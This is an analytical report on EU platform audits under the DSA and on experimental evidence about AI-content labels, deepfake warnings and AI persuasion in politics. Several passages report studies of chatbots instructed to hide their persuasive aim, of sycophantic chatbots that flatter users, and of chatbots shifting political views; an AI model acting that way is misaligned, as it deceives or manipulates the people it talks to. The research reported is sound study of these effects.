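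FTI examined whether X had analysed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks, and found basic gaps. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. FTI criticised X for describing this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without considering that leaving those posts up might also increase it.

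FTI gave negative opinions on X's analysis of what drives these risks and on its measures to reduce them. It declined to conclude whether X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that they existed. These findings don't establish how much disinformation users saw.

X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it, that the rules were unclear, and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. It then replaced FTI with BDO as its auditor. The second audit, X (2025), covers the period up to 30 June 2025, the day before the disinformation code became auditable. Albert reports that BDO gave no conclusion on the duties for which the Commission was investigating X.

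BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first cycle, auditors also issued disclaimers on systemic risk for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Albert says that by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

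The auditors' argument justifies giving a cautious opinion more than giving none. An auditor could state what it examined and give an opinion on that evidence, as FTI did. Otherwise, the public loses the auditor's opinion on the platforms that have given the Commission reason to investigate. X's change of auditor shows that a company can replace a critical auditor with one likely to withhold judgement, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically.

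More broadly, Albert criticizes most auditors for checking whether a company had a documented process but saying little about whether it worked. For example, the DSA requires a platform to do a new risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical effect on the risks. At least three audits recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments but didn't judge whether a particular feature should have had one.

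### Why auditors check the process

Auditors are willing to fail companies on duties that are easier to check. According to KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, 43% of reports in the 2024–2025 audits included a negative opinion on the duty to tell users promptly what a platform decided about content they reported and how to challenge that decision. Auditors can check this duty by looking at the messages and dates for a sample of decisions. The records of a fact-checking programme would similarly show how quickly a platform sent popular posts to fact-checkers.

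A platform can have a fact-checking programme and still miss most false posts. Before Meta ended its US programme, NewsGuard looked for posts that spread 30 Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation narratives. Meta had labelled only 14% of the posts NewsGuard found. That is evidence of poor coverage, but it doesn't show how much the labels reduced the spread of false claims.

To measure whether misinformation fell, people first have to agree on what counts as misinformation. A true statistic in a misleading argument is harder to classify than an invented battle. A platform could also appear to improve by adopting a narrower definition. An auditor could have fact-checkers with different political views judge the same posts independently and report how often they disagree.

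The auditor also needs data on what people saw. A platform might remove 900 of 1,000 false posts, but if the other 100 were by far the most popular, users may have seen almost as much false content as before. Counting removals wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor would need a random sample of views, which usually only the platform can provide. If 30 of 1,000 sampled views were of false posts, false posts would probably account for between 2% and 4% of all views.

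Even an accurate measurement doesn't show what caused a change. False claims about an election may become less common because the election is over. The best comparison would be an experiment in which the platform withholds a measure against false posts from a small, randomly chosen group of users. If 3% of that group's views were of false posts, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, the measure would have reduced exposure by a fifth. But the auditor would need to classify about 11,000 views from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The experiment could also understate the benefit, because a measure that discourages people from posting falsehoods would protect both groups.

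## What labels do to belief in false content

Labelling a misleading post, unlike removing it or showing it to fewer people, relies on viewers to discount it. For a provenance mark to reduce deception this way, someone has to mark the content, the mark has to survive, and the platform has to show a label. Viewers then have to notice the label, understand it, and believe or share the post less. Indicator's upload tests showed that the early steps often fail. Experiments skip these steps by showing people labelled content directly, so labels will probably have less effect in everyday use than the results below suggest.

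### Labels on images and headlines

Some labels identify content as AI-generated, while others warn that it may be misleading. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. The post had either no label or one of several. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

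In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that named AI and warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had no significant effect on willingness to share in either experiment. Some participants said they had missed the label at first, although they saw only one post.

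These experiments used only misleading posts, so they can't show whether labels help people tell true from false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested true and false headlines, written by people or by ChatGPT, on 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first study, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. Ratings fell about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and the drop was similar for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

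Part of the problem was how people understood the label. In the second study, the label had no significant effect when Altay and Gilardi told participants that AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Participants who got no explanation reacted much like those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. A clearer label could therefore prevent some unfair distrust, but it may not change what people do with a post. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found more detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images just as much.

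Labels may make people slightly worse at judging claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,354 people in the US and EU judged 24 posts. Half the posts made true claims, and half had AI-generated images. The label referred only to the image, but participants treated it as a judgment of the claim. They rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants shown labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with real photographs.

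On a standard measure of the ability to tell true from false, where zero means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, and one of the two groups shown labels saw some that were deliberately wrong. The survey also used an equal mix of posts, so distrusting every labelled post would work better on a real feed where most AI images accompanied false claims.

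### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

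Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views, and the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar pattern in a high-quality UK sample. The label made a text about a policy seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but it had no significant effect on support for the policy, so people can apparently accept an argument even when they doubt its author.

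*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) extended the test to live conversation. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label based on the EU's design. Almost everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, but they learned little from it, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot.

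A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This approach depends on the campaign publishing its real instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. An auditor with access to the chatbot's settings could compare the published instructions with the ones in use.

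More informative warnings don't always work well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with users. Among 2,610 participants, the more explicit warnings made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

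Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In their second experiment, with 275 participants, 87% of those who saw a deepfake version without a warning judged him guilty because of the video. A warning that this video was a deepfake reduced the share to 47%. The share was 10% among people who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession.

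Some viewers relied on the video even though they accepted the warning. In the first experiment, of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, 28 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. A third experiment, with a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, had similar results.

The groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, and the scenario was fictional, so participants may have accepted what the deepfake showed as true within the story. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, addressed the small group sizes with two experiments of 1,250 people each. The video in these experiments showed a deepfake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who had seen a warning still rated the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had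 never seen the video did. Even a warning combined with a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

This makes the partial effect of warnings much more certain, but the scenario was again fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky were on the team. Participants also saw the warning on its own for at least five seconds, so it was much harder to miss than a small label on a feed.

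### Why the results differ

| Study | Material | What people judged | Effect of the label or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | Whether the post's claim was true | Belief fell modestly |
| Altay and Gilardi | True and false headlines | Accuracy | Ratings fell slightly for both |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Support for the policy | No detectable change |
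| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversations about policy | Support for the policy | No detectable change from an AI label |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Deepfake confessions | Guilt | Belief fell a lot, but many still relied on the video |

An image or video is often evidence that something happened, so learning that AI made it removes a reason to believe the event occurred. Readers can assess the reasons in a policy argument for themselves, whoever wrote it, so a label probably matters less there. Labels also have more effect when people don't already know that AI made the content, and people talking to an obvious chatbot usually already know.

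A label's effect also depends on the surrounding content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label on human-written Airbnb profiles lowered trust only if participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar pattern for headlines, where the label's effect was 1.9 points when participants saw one kind of label and 3.6 when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels.

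Studies disagree partly because some measure people's opinions of a message instead of its effect on them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after reading, which is better evidence of persuasion because people may not know what has influenced them.

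### Trust in content without a label

When people see labels on some false posts, they may assume that the unlabeled ones are true, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, describes an earlier fact-checking experiment in which warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 3 points on a 100-point scale and raised belief in the others by about 1.

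Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label. The labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 9 points and raised that of unlabelled images by about 2. The wording of the label, "AI-generated" or "Misleading", made no measurable difference.

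At that ratio, five unlabelled AI images would roughly cancel the benefit of one label. If people viewed all the images equally often, labelling fewer than about one in six would increase overall belief in AI images. Instagram labelled only 14% in Indicator's 2026 test. This is only a rough warning, because viewers might infer less from a missing label if labels were that rare. The measured increase in belief in unlabelled images was also clearest for real photographs, where more trust is usually good. The increase for unlabelled AI images alone was about 1 point and could have been due to chance.

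*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports larger experiments, with 11,044 participants, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of this kind on headlines, but their margin of error includes an increase of about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the findings may not conflict. People may also draw stronger conclusions about unlabelled images than about unlabelled text.

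### Dismissing real recordings as fake

The second side effect is the "liar's dividend". As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can more easily claim it is a deepfake.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments provide some evidence for this, because they also put false warnings on real videos. In the second experiment, 90% of viewers judged the official guilty based on the real confession without a warning, and 66% did so after a warning that it was a deepfake. In the third, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, and the change in average guilt ratings was not statistically significant. These warnings seemed to come from the platform, and a politician's own denial might be less convincing. The experiments therefore show how a liar could benefit, but not how often such denials work.

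Even a general warning that deepfakes exist made the real confession less convincing. It lowered viewers' average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, although they were not significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

Provenance on authentic content could make false denials harder. If a journalist's camera signed the footage, the journalist could publish the record, and a politician who called the footage fake would have to explain how it got a valid signature. The Nikon case showed that a fake can sometimes get one, but experts can investigate that more specific claim. Secret recordings on ordinary phones, which often expose wrongdoing, are less likely to have a signed record. If signatures became common, liars could also cite a missing signature as evidence that a real recording is fake.

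Labels on authentic content might also reduce the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in the fact-checking research, adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the effect. But fact-checkers had verified those headlines, whereas a camera's signature doesn't verify the caption. A "captured by a camera" label could make a real photograph with a false caption more convincing.

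### How much misinformation labels can reach

AI-made political advertising grew quickly during the 2026 US midterms. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By late October, the number had passed 200, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). Spending had reached $137 million by then, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, 2026) later put the total at $187 million.

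Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of these video ads did not disclose their use of AI. No federal rule required disclosure, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which engagement fell for content with an AI label, which gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use when they don't have to.

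These figures count uses of AI, whether or not they were deceptive. Some campaigns used it to replace stock footage, while one ad contained a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The counts are minimums, because researchers can list only the ads they recognise as AI-made. They also don't give AI's share of all misleading political content, which would require counting the misleading content made without AI.

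That share could be small, because misleading people rarely requires AI. A campaign can put the wrong date on a real photograph, cut a quotation short or make a false statement. None of these would get an AI label, and the survey of 1,354 people suggests that labels on other content could make the misdated photograph more believable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 misleading posts contain AI-generated material. If half of those carry a mark that survives, platforms label half of the marked posts, and 80% of viewers notice the label, labels will reach the equivalent of 40 posts, or 4% of the total. Belief in those 40 would fall only modestly. Improving one step therefore helps little while the others stay weak. Labels could matter much more for realistic fake videos, since most of them require AI.

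### Does AI make the problem worse?

Counting fake images and videos may miss AI's main effect, which could be persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments in which short conversations with chatbots changed political attitudes, sometimes for weeks, and others in which leading models matched or outperformed human persuaders. A 12.6-point shift is large for such a short conversation. A campaign can also use the same chatbot to talk to everyone who is willing, while a human canvasser can hold only a few conversations an hour.

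But participants in these studies agreed to take part and had to read the message or talk to the chatbot. Most people could ignore a campaign's chatbot, and producing a million messages doesn't mean a million people will read them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the average shift on other issues may be smaller.

Persuasion isn't necessarily misinformation. Chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed the chatbot in their experiment to use facts and evidence. A chatbot could use the same skill to promote a false claim, but a label that only says "AI" doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

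The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people who engage with it, but they provide little evidence of how many people it misleads in everyday life. To estimate that number, researchers would need platforms' records of who encounters AI-made messages and chatbots, and a way to track what those people believe afterwards.
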